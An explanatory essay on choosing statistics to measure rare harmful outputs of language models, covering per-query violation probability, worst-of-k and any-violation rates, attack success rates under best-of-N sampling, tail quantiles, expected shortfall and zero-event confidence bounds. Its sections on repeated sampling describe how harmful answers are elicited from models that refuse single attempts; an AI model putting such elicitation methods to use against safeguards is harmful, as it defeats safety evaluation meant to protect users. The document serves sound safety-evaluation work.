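# Choosing summary statistics for rare harmful outputs of language models

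## What is being counted when a model's harmful outputs are measured?

Before releasing a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, a developer usually sends it a set of test queries, checks the answers for harm, and reports a summary statistic, such as the percentage of harmful answers. This single number summarizes thousands of separate judgements. Most reasonable statistics lead to similar conclusions about a failure that occurs in one answer out of five, but they can lead to different conclusions about one that occurs once in a million answers. A developer who picks the wrong statistic for such a rare failure may release the model believing that the failure does not exist.

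### One query, many possible outputs

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At every step the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the software usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are drawn. An answer of a few hundred words takes hundreds of draws, so the same query can produce many different answers. A model therefore has a probability distribution over answers to a query rather than a fixed answer, and it may refuse a request a thousand times and comply on the next attempt.

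In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested the same models and requests in two ways, first with one fixed answer per request and then with many sampled answers. They gave five fairly small models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public safety benchmark, without any jailbreak tricks. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B picked the most likely token at every step, and so gave one fixed answer, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful response. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful response. Olmo-3-7B had the lowest single-answer rate of the five models, 0.3%, which rose to 17.9% with repeated sampling. These percentages probably do not carry over to the largest commercial systems, but repeated sampling should still reveal harmful responses that a single fixed answer misses,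 since those systems also sample their answers.

Chance therefore affects both which query arrives, out of a large population of possible queries, and which of many possible outputs the model produces for it. Angell and colleagues argue that existing safety tests have mostly explored the variety of queries. Testers collect or search for many prompts and then sample one or a few outputs for each.

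Two quantities separate these sources of chance. The first is the per-query violation probability, p(x), which is the chance that one sampled output to query x is a violation, meaning an output that a fixed rule or judge labels as harmful. Angell and colleagues call p(x) "query-risk", while Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it "elicitation probability". Because the query is fixed, the only remaining chance is in sampling the output. Evaluators usually can't read p(x) directly from a model, so they estimate it from samples. For example, if an evaluator samples 1,000 outputs to one query and finds three violations, the estimate is 0.003.

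The mean violation rate, μ, is the average of p(x) over the whole population of queries:

μ = E[p(x)]

The quantity μ equals the expected share of outputs that are violations when each query gets one output. Most published safety percentages are estimates of something like μ.

Averaging p(x) over queries hides how violations are distributed among them. Suppose that model A has a p(x) of 0.001 for every query, while model B always produces a violation on one query in a thousand and never on the rest. Both have a μ of 0.001. A tester who draws fresh queries and samples one output from each will see about one violation per thousand outputs from either model, and no amount of such data will distinguish them. Sampling the same queries again would distinguish them, because model B's violations would recur on the same few queries, while model A's would occur on different ones each time. The developer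 could then find and fix model B's failures, but any user who repeated a request to model A enough times would eventually get a violation.

Real models seem to lie between these extremes, with p(x) varying enormously from query to query. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a study of how refusals change with random seed and temperature, finds that judging a prompt by a single response misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, and recommends at least three samples per prompt. Three may well be enough to show what a model usually does with a prompt, but they will usually miss rare behaviour. If p(x) is 0.001, all three samples will be harmless 99.7% of the time.

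### Judges, scores and labels

The judge that decides which outputs are harmful may be a person, another language model, or a mechanical rule. In some experiments, Jones and colleagues counted an output as useful to a wrongdoer if it contained a chosen keyword. Judges make mistakes and disagree, so every measured rate is strictly the rate of outputs that a particular judge flagged.

Many judges give a score instead of a yes or no. The StrongREJECT judge that Angell and colleagues used scores each output 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they counted outputs scoring 0.75 or above as harmful. Their choice of cut-off partly determines p(x). If they had set it at 0.5, every p(x) would have stayed the same or gone up.

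Evaluators can also average the scores instead of applying a cut-off, but two batches with the same average can have different violation rates. If one of 1,000 outputs scores 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.001. The average is the same if four of 1,000 outputs score 0.25 and the rest score 0. With a cut-off of 0.75, however, the first batch has one violation and the second has none. An evaluator worried about mildly bad advice might reasonably prefer the average, but when the concern is a single serious output, the average can hide it.

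### The population of queries

Because μ is an average over queries, it depends on both the model and the query distribution. For example, a chatbot might have a p(x) of one in a thousand on the 1% of its traffic that concerns sensitive subjects, and one in ten million on the other 99%. Its mean rate over all traffic would then be about one in 100,000, and almost all of that would come from the sensitive 1%. A test set of only sensitive queries would give a rate about a hundred times higher. If sensitive queries grew to 2% of traffic, μ would roughly double even if the model did not change.

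Developers often build test sets from hard cases because a test that every model passes cannot show improvement. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an updated GPT-5 model met the company's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI had chosen conversations likely to provoke a bad response, and it warned that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The remaining 9% is therefore useful for comparing the two versions, but not for estimating how often ChatGPT fails its users.

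Researchers can instead draw test queries from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues sampled user turns uniformly from recent ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to that point, and had a new model write the next reply. A "query" here is the whole preceding conversation, which may run to many exchanges. They excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, among other traffic, so their rates apply only to the remaining traffic.

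### Test scale and deployment scale

Safety test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, as Jones and colleagues note, while deployed models process billions a day. Query volume, Q, is the number of queries a model answers in a stated period. *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a United Nations University summary of research by OpenAI and academic economists, puts ChatGPT's query volume at more than 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, or roughly 29,000 a second. *How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI's own account of that research, gives 700 million weekly users.

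The daily figure is almost certainly too low now. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) that in early November 2026 Adam Fry, OpenAI's head of consumer products, put weekly users at 1.2 billion. If each person sends as many messages as in mid-2025, the daily total would be a little over four billion.

The expected number of violations is the query volume times the mean rate, Qμ. At a rate of one in a million, one million queries a day produce an average of one violation a day, and 2.5 billion produce 2,500. A developer testing 1,000 queries at a time from the same traffic would have to run about a thousand tests to expect to see one violation.

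If each query independently has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a violation, a system that handles a million queries a day will average one violation a day. The chance of at least one violation on a given day is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. About 37% of days would have no violations, another 37% would have exactly one, and the remaining 26% or so would have two or more. Angell and colleagues use this same example and treat the chance of at least one violation as roughly equal to the expected number, but that approximation works only when the expected number is well below one. The two statistics diverge at the query volumes that deployed systems handle.

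Jones and colleagues stress that this problem remains even if test queries come from exactly the same distribution as deployment queries. Better sampling of users corrects a mismatch between test and use, but the test would still have six orders of magnitude fewer queries than deployment.

Much larger tests narrow the gap without closing it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's public account of the work by Williams and colleagues, describes an analysis of about 1.3 million conversations. OpenAI says that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume, a behaviour at that limit would occur 12,500 times a day. OpenAI adds that a failure arising once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a million-sample run. The chance of seeing it at least once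 is a little under 10%.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) observes that most studies of repeated prompting report how often answers flip or agree, but do not estimate how many incidents to expect at realistic query volumes.

### Units of counting

Safety reports use several denominators for violation rates. An evaluator can count violations per output, per turn (one reply within a conversation), per conversation, per user over some period, or per agent run, where an agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions such as searching the web or editing files. These rates can differ severalfold for the same behaviour in the same traffic.

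OpenAI's 2025 report on sensitive conversations is an unusually clear example because it gives figures in two units side by side. The figures measure signs of distress or attachment in conversations rather than violations, but the arithmetic of units is the same.

| Signs in ChatGPT conversations, as estimated by OpenAI | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
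| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two figures in the suicide row aren't directly comparable, because the figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. In each of the other two rows, both figures use the same definition, and the share of users is five to seven times the share of messages. The share of users is higher because one flagged message is enough to count a user, and users send many messages.

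The ratio of the user rate to the message rate depends on how the flagged messages are spread across users. The mid-2025 totals imply about 25 messages per user per week. Suppose everyone sends exactly 25. If no user sent more than one message showing emotional attachment in a week, a message rate of 0.03% would mean that 0.75% of users sent one. If affected users showed attachment in every message, the share of users would also be 0.03%. OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% lies between the two and implies around five such messages a week from each affected user. This calculation is rough and uses figures from a few months apart, but it shows that multiplication alone can't convert a rate per message into a rate per user. The same is true of converting a rate per turn into a rate per conversation.

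The difference between per-turn and per-run rates is even larger for agents. Williams and colleagues report chatbot misbehaviour per 100,000 turns and grade only the final reply in each sampled conversation, but they note that a typical agent run can involve hundreds of tool calls. If each of 300 actions independently had a one-in-100,000 chance of a violation, about one run in 330 would contain at least one. A developer could truthfully publish either number, but a reader who compared the per-action rate with a competitor's per-run rate would draw the wrong conclusion.

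### Four families of statistic

The statistics in use fall into four families, which differ in how they treat variation in p(x) and in the severity of outputs. Mean rates and mean scores average over all the outputs in a sample, and multiplying the mean violation rate by the number of outputs expected in deployment gives an expected number of incidents. Worst-of-k scores take the highest harm score among k outputs to the same query, usually averaged over queries, and so describe how harmful the worst output is when someone asks repeatedly. Any-violation probabilities give the chance of at least one violation, either in k samples of one query or across all the queries of a deployment. Tail estimates describe the riskiest queries or most harmful outputs, using either the level that only a small stated fraction exceed (a tail quantile) or the average harm within that fraction (expected shortfall).

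## What does each summary statistic measure, and when do they disagree?

Suppose that every query to model A has a probability p(x) of 0.0001 of producing a violation, while model B always fails on one query in 10,000 and never on the rest. The mean failure rate μ is then 0.0001 for both. If a tester picks one query at random and samples 10,000 outputs for it, the chance of seeing at least one violation is 63% for model A and 0.01% for model B. If the tester instead picks 10,000 different queries at random and samples one output for each, the chance is 63% for both models.

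The table defines the main statistics. S is the harm score of an output, from 0 to 1, and Fₓ(s) is the chance that an output sampled for query x scores s or less. E[ ] means an average over the query distribution and, for the mean score, also over sampled outputs.

| Statistic | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | E[S] | How harmful outputs are on average |
| Mean violation rate, μ | E[p(x)] | The expected share of outputs that are violations |
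| Worst-of-k score | E[∫₀¹ (1 − Fₓ(s)^k) ds] | How harmful the worst of k outputs to the same query is, on average |
| Any-violation rate at k | E[1 − (1 − p(x))^k] | The share of queries that produce at least one violation in k samples |
| Deployment any-violation probability | 1 − (1 − μ)^Q | The chance of at least one violation across Q independent queries |
| Share of queries above a threshold τ | P(p(x) > τ) | How common risky queries are |
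| Tail quantile, q_α | Smallest v with P(p(x) > v) ≤ α | The risk that at most a fraction α of queries exceed |
| Expected shortfall, ES_α | (1/α) ∫₀^α q_u du | The average risk within the worst fraction α of queries |

Evaluators can also compute the tail quantile and expected shortfall for harm scores, by replacing p(x) with S.

### Mean scores and mean rates

If a judge only gives 0 or 1, the mean score and the mean violation rate are the same number. With graded scores, the two are connected through the cut-off for a violation. The mean of any score between 0 and 1 can be written as

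E[S] = ∫₀¹ P(S > s) ds

Here P(S > s) is the violation rate an evaluator would report with a cut-off at s. The mean score is therefore the average of the violation rates at every cut-off, and a cut-off of 0.05 has the same weight as one of 0.95.

This averaging can hide rare but serious harm, as two more imaginary models show. Every output of model C scores 0.01. Model D scores 1.0 on a random 1% of its outputs and 0 on the rest. Both have a mean score of 0.01, but only model D produces seriously harmful outputs.

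Averaging also relies on the spacing of the judge's scale, because it treats a hundred outputs scored 0.01 as being as bad as one scored 1.0. A judge may rank outputs sensibly even if an output it scores 1.0 isn't a hundred times as bad as one it scores 0.01. Violation rates and quantiles need only the ranking, so they are safer when the scores are somewhat arbitrary.

### The worst of k outputs

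Evaluators looked beyond averages before chatbots became popular. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) collected 100,000 sentence openings from web text, sampled 25 continuations of each from language models, and scored the continuations for toxicity with Perspective API, a widely used commercial classifier. They averaged the highest score for each opening across openings and called the result expected maximum toxicity. They also reported the share of openings with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more, which is an any-violation rate at k = 25.

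For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the expected maximum toxicity was 0.51 on non-toxic openings and 0.75 on toxic ones. The any-violation rate, which is the share of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation, was 48% for non-toxic openings and 88% for toxic ones.

The formula for the worst-of-k score follows from the fact that the highest of k scores is at most s only if all k are. For independent samples of one query, this has probability Fₓ(s)^k, so the maximum exceeds s with probability 1 − Fₓ(s)^k. Integrating this probability over s gives the average maximum, just as integration gave the mean score above. In *Show Your Work*, Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019) derived the same kind of expression for the expected performance of the best of n training runs, and noted that it reduces to the ordinary mean when n is 1.

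If scores can only be 0 or 1, the highest of k scores is 1 whenever any of the k outputs is a violation, so the worst-of-k score equals the any-violation rate at k. With graded scores, the worst-of-k score is the average of the any-violation rates across all cut-offs, so it reflects some information about severity that the any-violation rate at a single cut-off does not.

Whether the expected maximum measures severity depends on what the judge's scores mean. Gehman and colleagues took a higher expected maximum to mean more toxic worst cases, but they also noted that Perspective's scores are calibrated as probabilities that a text is toxic. A score of 0.9 would then mean that the text is very likely toxic, but it may still be only a mild insult.

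### From pass@k to any-violation rates

Research on code generation uses the same arithmetic for successes. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested OpenAI's Codex model on 164 programming problems. Their statistic, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled programs passes automatic tests. They credited the metric to Kulal and colleagues (2019) and added an unbiased estimator for it. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

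A programmer who can run the tests needs only one working program, so pass@k suits that task. An attacker similarly needs only one harmful answer from a model, and researchers who study attacks call the same statistic ASR@k, for attack success rate. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the expected share of harmful queries on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. Under this definition, each attempt can reword the query, so the success probability describes the underlying request rather than one exact wording.

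"Attack success rate" usually refers to the share of goals that at least one attack achieved. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because it sounds like the share of attacks that succeed.

One success in eight attempts is not enough for a customer service agent, so *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. It tested agents on simulated requests to shops and airlines, such as returning an item or changing a flight. An agent built on GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

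An any-violation rate is pass@k if a violation counts as a "success", and one minus pass^k if a safe output does. A safety claim about repeated use therefore resembles a claim about reliability, since the model has to produce a safe output every time.

Researchers still use pass^k. *SEATauBench* (2026), a test of agents in Southeast Asian languages, measures robustness by dividing pass^3 by the single-attempt success rate. The ratio is 1 if an agent gets the same result on every attempt at a task, even if it always fails the same half of its tasks. An agent can therefore have a high ratio because it is consistent and still perform poorly.

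### Why variation between queries lowers the any-violation rate

Models A and B differ so much under repeated sampling because a query can only be counted once. The chance of at least one violation in k samples of a query with risk p is

f(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The probability that a query produces at least one violation in k samples rises steeply when p is small, then flattens as it approaches 1, where increasing p further adds almost nothing. Model B's risk is all in a few queries that would produce a violation on the first sample, so the other 9,999 samples add nothing. Model A has the same total risk spread over every query, so repeated sampling can turn it into violations.

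The general result is an application of Jensen's inequality. The second derivative of f is −k(k − 1)(1 − p)^(k−2), which is never positive for p between 0 and 1, so f is concave: it curves downwards. A concave curve never rises above its tangent at any point. Taking the tangent at the mean, μ, gives

f(p) ≤ f(μ) + f′(μ)(p − μ)

Averaging both sides over queries removes the last term, because p − μ averages to zero. Díaz, Serna and Martínez (2023), in *Random Variables and Expectation (III)*, use the same tangent argument to prove the inequality for convex functions, where the sign is reversed. What remains here is

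E[1 − (1 − p)^k] ≤ 1 − (1 − μ)^k

The any-violation rate also has a lower limit of μ, because sampling a query more than once cannot reduce the chance of a violation (f(p) ≥ p). For any model with a mean violation rate of 0.0001, the any-violation rate at 10,000 samples is therefore between 0.01% and 63%. Model B is at the lower limit and model A is at the upper limit. A model with a p(x) of 0.01 on 1% of queries and zero on the rest also has a μ of 0.0001, and its any-violation rate at 10,000 samples is almost exactly 1%.

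Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. If every problem had had the same 28.8% chance of success per sample, 100 samples would have solved essentially all of them. But the chance varied widely between problems, and Chen and colleagues list three with per-sample success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Even with 100 samples, Codex would solve the hardest of these only about 39% of the time.

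For pass^k the inequality is reversed, because p^k is convex. An agent with the same 61% chance on every task would succeed on all eight attempts about 2% of the time. Yao and colleagues measured about 25%, which suggests that GPT-4o handled some tasks reliably and others badly.

The evidence on toxicity is less direct. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study, finds that 4.2% of GPT-2's outputs score above 0.5 for toxicity. If every prompt carried the same risk, 66% of prompts would produce a toxic output within 25 samples. Gehman and colleagues measured 48% on non-toxic prompts, which is lower, as expected if risk varies between prompts. But the two studies may differ in their prompts and scoring, so I would not put much weight on the size of the difference.

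Chouldechova and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by sampling 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts from Llama 2 chat models under many sampling settings. The mean single-response success rate stayed at around 20% under all but the most random settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses increased as sampling became more random. The success probability fell for many prompts, but for others it rose from practically zero to slightly above it, and 49 samples were often enough to detect the change.

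### Why figures for different k cannot be compared

Both the worst-of-k score and the any-violation rate can only stay the same or rise as k grows, because a larger sample gives more opportunities for a bad output. When Gehman and colleagues had GPT-2 generate text without a prompt, the same model's expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 over 25 outputs and 0.65 over 100.

Even so, studies do compare figures for different k. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss an earlier study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. The 89% came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the 31% came from a single response. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. A method that rarely works can look almost perfect under the first measure, because a request with a success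 probability of at least 0.01 per attempt has at least a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

*RealToxicityPrompts* also has a smaller mismatch in the number of outputs sampled per prompt. Gehman and colleagues tested several methods for making GPT-2 less toxic. One of them, PPLM, took 14 seconds per output, so they sampled only 10 outputs per prompt instead of 25. On non-toxic prompts, the any-violation rate was 17% for PPLM with 10 samples and 23% for further training on non-toxic text with 25. These figures can't show which method worked better, because PPLM's rate at 25 samples could be anywhere from 17%, if all the risk came from prompts that always fail, to 37%, if every prompt carried the same risk.

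Converting a rate from one k to another, including back to a single sample, therefore requires knowing how p(x) varies between queries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a test in which every request received at least one answer without a standard refusal phrase in 100 samples, and cautions that such a rate does not itself estimate the failure probability per response. If every query had a p(x) of 0.05, the any-violation rate at 100 samples would be 99.4%, and if every query had a p(x) of 0.5, it would be almost exactly 100%.

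The choice of k can change which model looks safer. If model C's constant score were 0.05 instead of 0.01, its worst-of-k score would be 0.05 for every k, while model D's would be 1 − 0.99^k. Model D would then look safer up to k = 5 and more dangerous from k = 6 onwards. Feng and colleagues observed such a reversal when they compared two attack methods against GPT-4.1-mini. The method that was less successful on a single attempt had overtaken the other by 15 attempts. Card and colleagues found the same pattern in model training, where a simple classifier outperformed a neural network with fewer than 10 training runs but did worse with more. They recommended reporting the whole curve over the number of runs, which would also be sensible for worst-of-k scores.

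### Fresh queries, repeated queries and fixed lists

Variation in p(x) stops mattering when every output answers a new, independently drawn query. Under model B, 10,000 fresh queries avoid the failing one-in-10,000 with probability 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. Under model A, each of the 10,000 outputs is safe with probability 0.9999, which leads to the same 37%. In general, the chance of no violation in n fresh queries is

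E[(1 − p(x₁)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ))] = E[1 − p(x₁)] × … × E[1 − p(xₙ)] = (1 − μ)^n

Because the queries are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, so the chance of at least one violation is exactly 1 − (1 − μ)^n, whatever the distribution of p(x). Setting n to the query volume, Q, gives the deployment any-violation probability.

A developer who knows μ accurately therefore needs nothing else to calculate this probability, provided that queries are independent. Real traffic will break that assumption to some extent, for example when a prompt spreads on social media and thousands of people send it on the same day.

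The formula changes again if the developer already knows which queries the model will receive, as might happen when a company runs a fixed list of documents through a model. Jones and colleagues call the relevant quantity "aggregate risk":

1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ))

Suppose a list of 10,000 queries contains exactly one on which model B always fails. The chance of at least one violation is then 100% for model B and 63% for model A. For a fixed list, variation in p(x) raises the chance of a violation above 1 − (1 − p̄)^n, where p̄ is the average risk of the queries on the list. When a tester instead repeats a single random query, variation lowers that chance.

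The results for fixed lists and fresh queries are consistent. A randomly drawn list of 10,000 queries has a 37% chance of containing no query on which model B fails, in which case the risk is zero. Otherwise, a violation is certain. Averaged over all such lists, the probability of a violation is 63%, the same as for fresh queries.

The number of violations also fluctuates around its average by a different amount in each case. The next table shows this fluctuation, measured as variance. The average is one violation per 10,000 outputs for both models in every row.

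| How the 10,000 outputs arise | Chance of a violation, A | Chance of a violation, B | Variance, A | Variance, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random query, repeated | 63% | 0.01% | 1 | 9,999 |
| Fresh queries, one output each | 63% | 63% | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed list with one query on which B always fails | 63% | 100% | 1 | 0 |

With a repeated query, model B almost always produces no violations and very occasionally produces 10,000, while with the fixed list it produces exactly one every time. *Bernoulli Trials, Poisson Trials, Surprising Variances, and Jensen's Inequality* (Nedelman and Wallenius, 1986) discusses the general rule that, for a fixed list with a given average probability, the number of successes varies most when all the probabilities are equal. Many authors had called this surprising, since unequal probabilities seem like they should add variation. They do add it when chance also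 decides which probability applies to the whole batch, as with the repeated query.

### Thresholds and tail quantiles

Sampling one output per fresh query cannot distinguish models A and B, so an evaluator who wants to know whether risk is concentrated has to look at the distribution of p(x). One option is to measure the share of queries with p(x) above some threshold τ, which Jones and colleagues call "behavior frequency". With a threshold of 0.5, the share is zero for model A and 0.01% for model B. With a threshold of 0.00005, it is 100% for model A and still 0.01% for model B. The higher threshold counts only queries that usually fail, while the lower one counts all queries with any appreciable risk, so the ranking of the two models depends on which of these concerns the evaluator.

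A tail quantile is the level of risk that a chosen share of queries meets or exceeds. For model A, every quantile is 0.0001. For model B, the quantile for the worst 1% of queries is zero, because fewer than 1% of queries carry any risk, while the quantile for the worst 0.001% is 1. Jones and colleagues write the tail fraction as 1/n, because the quantile at that fraction is roughly the highest risk to expect among n deployment queries. Test sets are usually too small to measure quantiles at such small fractions directly, so evaluators have to extrapolate.

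They also use the highest p(x) among n sampled queries, which they call the worst-query risk. It resembles a worst-of-k score but takes the maximum over queries instead of outputs. With 10,000 queries to model B, the worst-query risk has a 63% chance of being 1 and is otherwise 0.

A quantile does not change if the cases beyond it get worse. Banks have long used quantiles of their losses, called value at risk, and Acerbi and Tasche (2001) criticised them for this reason in *Expected Shortfall*. They pointed out that value at risk gives the minimum loss in the worst cases, when it would be more natural to ask for the expected loss in those cases.

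### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall is the average within the worst fraction α of cases. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) lists conditional value at risk (CVaR) and average value at risk among its other names. An evaluator can calculate it from a sample by sorting the cases from worst to best and averaging the first fraction α of them. When α is 100%, it equals the ordinary mean.

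Over the worst 1% of queries, model A has an expected shortfall of 0.0001. Model B has an expected shortfall of 0.01, because it always fails on one in a hundred of those queries. Model B therefore looks a hundred times worse than model A by expected shortfall, but it looks safer by the tail quantile at the same 1%, which is zero for model B.

Expected shortfall also separates models C and D, which had the same mean score. Out of 1,000 outputs, model D will typically have ten that score 1.0. The worst 5% consists of these ten plus 40 that score zero, so the expected shortfall is 0.2. For model C it is 0.01. If the evaluator looks only at the worst 1%, the expected shortfall is 1.0 for model D and 0.01 for model C.

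Evaluators have to be careful with tied scores here. A common shortcut is to find the quantile and then average every case at or above it. Model D's quantile for the worst 5% is zero, and every output scores at least zero, so the shortcut averages all the outputs and returns 0.01, the same as for model C. Acerbi and Tasche's definition removes the excess cases. In terms of harm scores, it is

ES_α = (1/α) × {E[S × 1(S ≥ q_α)] − q_α × (P(S ≥ q_α) − α)}

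where 1(S ≥ q_α) equals 1 for outputs at or above the quantile and 0 for the rest. For model D this gives 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, as it should. In Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, the two note that most definitions agree when losses vary continuously and can differ when they do not. Many harm judges use only a handful of score levels, so ties are likely to be common.

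Acerbi and Tasche object to quantiles mainly because the quantile of a total score can exceed the sum of the separate quantiles. Suppose that an evaluator scores outputs for two independent kinds of harm, and each kind occurs in 4% of outputs and scores 1 when it does. The quantile for the worst 5% is zero for each kind. But 7.8% of outputs contain at least one of the two, so the quantile of the total score is 1. The expected shortfall of a total score is never more than the sum of the separate expected shortfalls. In this example, it is 0.8 for each kind of harm and about 1.03 for the total.

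Researchers have recently applied expected shortfall to language models. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses it to measure the toxicity of responses from Llama 2 7B, most of which score low while a few score very high. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) proposes a way to control expected shortfall as the responses gradually become more toxic.

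*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) reports the largest comparison of models, which tested 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models judged each response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims, and the researchers combined these judgements into one harm score with no fixed upper limit. They report that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in their tails. Their table of overall scores gives weaker support for using a separate tail statistic, because only one pair of models changes order between the mean and the expected shortfall for the worst 5% of prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.45 against 0.46) but a slightly higher expected shortfall (3.78 against 3.50). Only about 45 prompts determine each tail figure, and the researchers caution that some neighbouring models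 are statistically indistinguishable.

An expected shortfall can also be calculated over either queries or single outputs. It distinguishes models A and B when calculated over queries ranked by p(x), but not over single outputs to fresh queries, because one output in 10,000 is a violation under either model. Abhishek and colleagues scored one response to each prompt, so a bad result in their tail could come from a prompt that the model always handles badly or from an unlucky draw on one that it usually handles well.

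## What can a limited, imperfectly judged sample show?

Suppose a developer samples one output for each of 300 randomly chosen queries, and a perfect judge finds no violations. The estimated violation rate is zero, but a model with a mean violation rate μ of 0.5% would pass the same test 22% of the time. The result counts against much higher rates, because a model with a μ of 2% would pass only 0.2% of the time.

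### Zero observed violations

The chance that N independent outputs contain no violations is (1 − μ)^N. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − μ)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives N ln(1 − μ) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small rates ln(1 − μ) is close to −μ, so the bound is

μ ≤ 3/N

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, a 1983 medical paper. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, by Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), recommended it to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications.

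The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or 0.99% for 300 clean outputs. It is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson method, which also covers samples that contain violations. The method finds the violation rate at which a sample would have only a 5% chance of containing as few violations as were observed. The table gives the results for small rates.

| Violations observed | 95% upper bound on μ | Outputs needed to exclude 1 in 1,000 | Outputs needed to exclude 1 in a million |
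|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/N | 3,000 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/N | 4,700 | 4.7 million |
| 3 | 7.8/N | 7,800 | 7.8 million |
| 10 | 17.0/N | 17,000 | 17 million |

These bounds are one-sided. Many statistics packages report a two-sided 95% interval instead, whose upper end for a clean sample is about 3.7/N.

The textbook interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, fails when a sample contains no violations, because the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) makes this point about clinical studies, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the same approximation for language model tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. When violations are rare, I would extend the warning to much larger tests, because the approximation's accuracy depends on the number of violations, and 10,000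 outputs may contain only two.

Self-driving cars are the classic engineering case. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from the US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

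An upper bound is easy to misuse as an estimate of the violation rate. A model with no violations in 300 outputs has an upper bound of 1%, while a model with five violations in 10,000 has an upper bound of about 0.1%. The second model's bound is lower mainly because its developer tested it more.

Combining bounds causes a similar problem. If traffic divides equally into ten subjects and a developer finds no violations in 300 outputs on each, every subject has an upper bound of 1%. The average of the ten bounds is 1%, but the 3,000 clean outputs together support a bound of 0.1% on the overall rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three because its pessimism compounds in this way. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with a stated prior belief about the rate. A developer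 could base that belief on tests of earlier models, but the analysis would then depend on the new model resembling the old ones.

### The size of the error

Once violations do appear, the natural estimate of μ is their share of the sample. Its standard error is √(μ(1 − μ)/N). Dividing by μ gives the relative error, which for rare violations is approximately

1/√(Nμ)

Since Nμ is the expected number of violations, the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many violations the sample contains. With about 100 violations, the relative error is 10%, whether the sample has 1,000 outputs or 100 million.

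OpenAI's deployment simulations cover about 1.3 million conversations and have a stated limit of one in 200,000 messages. If one message from each conversation counted as a sample, a behaviour at that limit would appear 6.5 times on average, with a relative error of 39%. That count is enough to detect the behaviour but not to tell reliably whether it is half as common in a new model.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, requires observing 96 failures, which is (1.96/0.2)². At the fatality rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving for the same fleet. At a violation rate of one in a million, it would take 96 million outputs.

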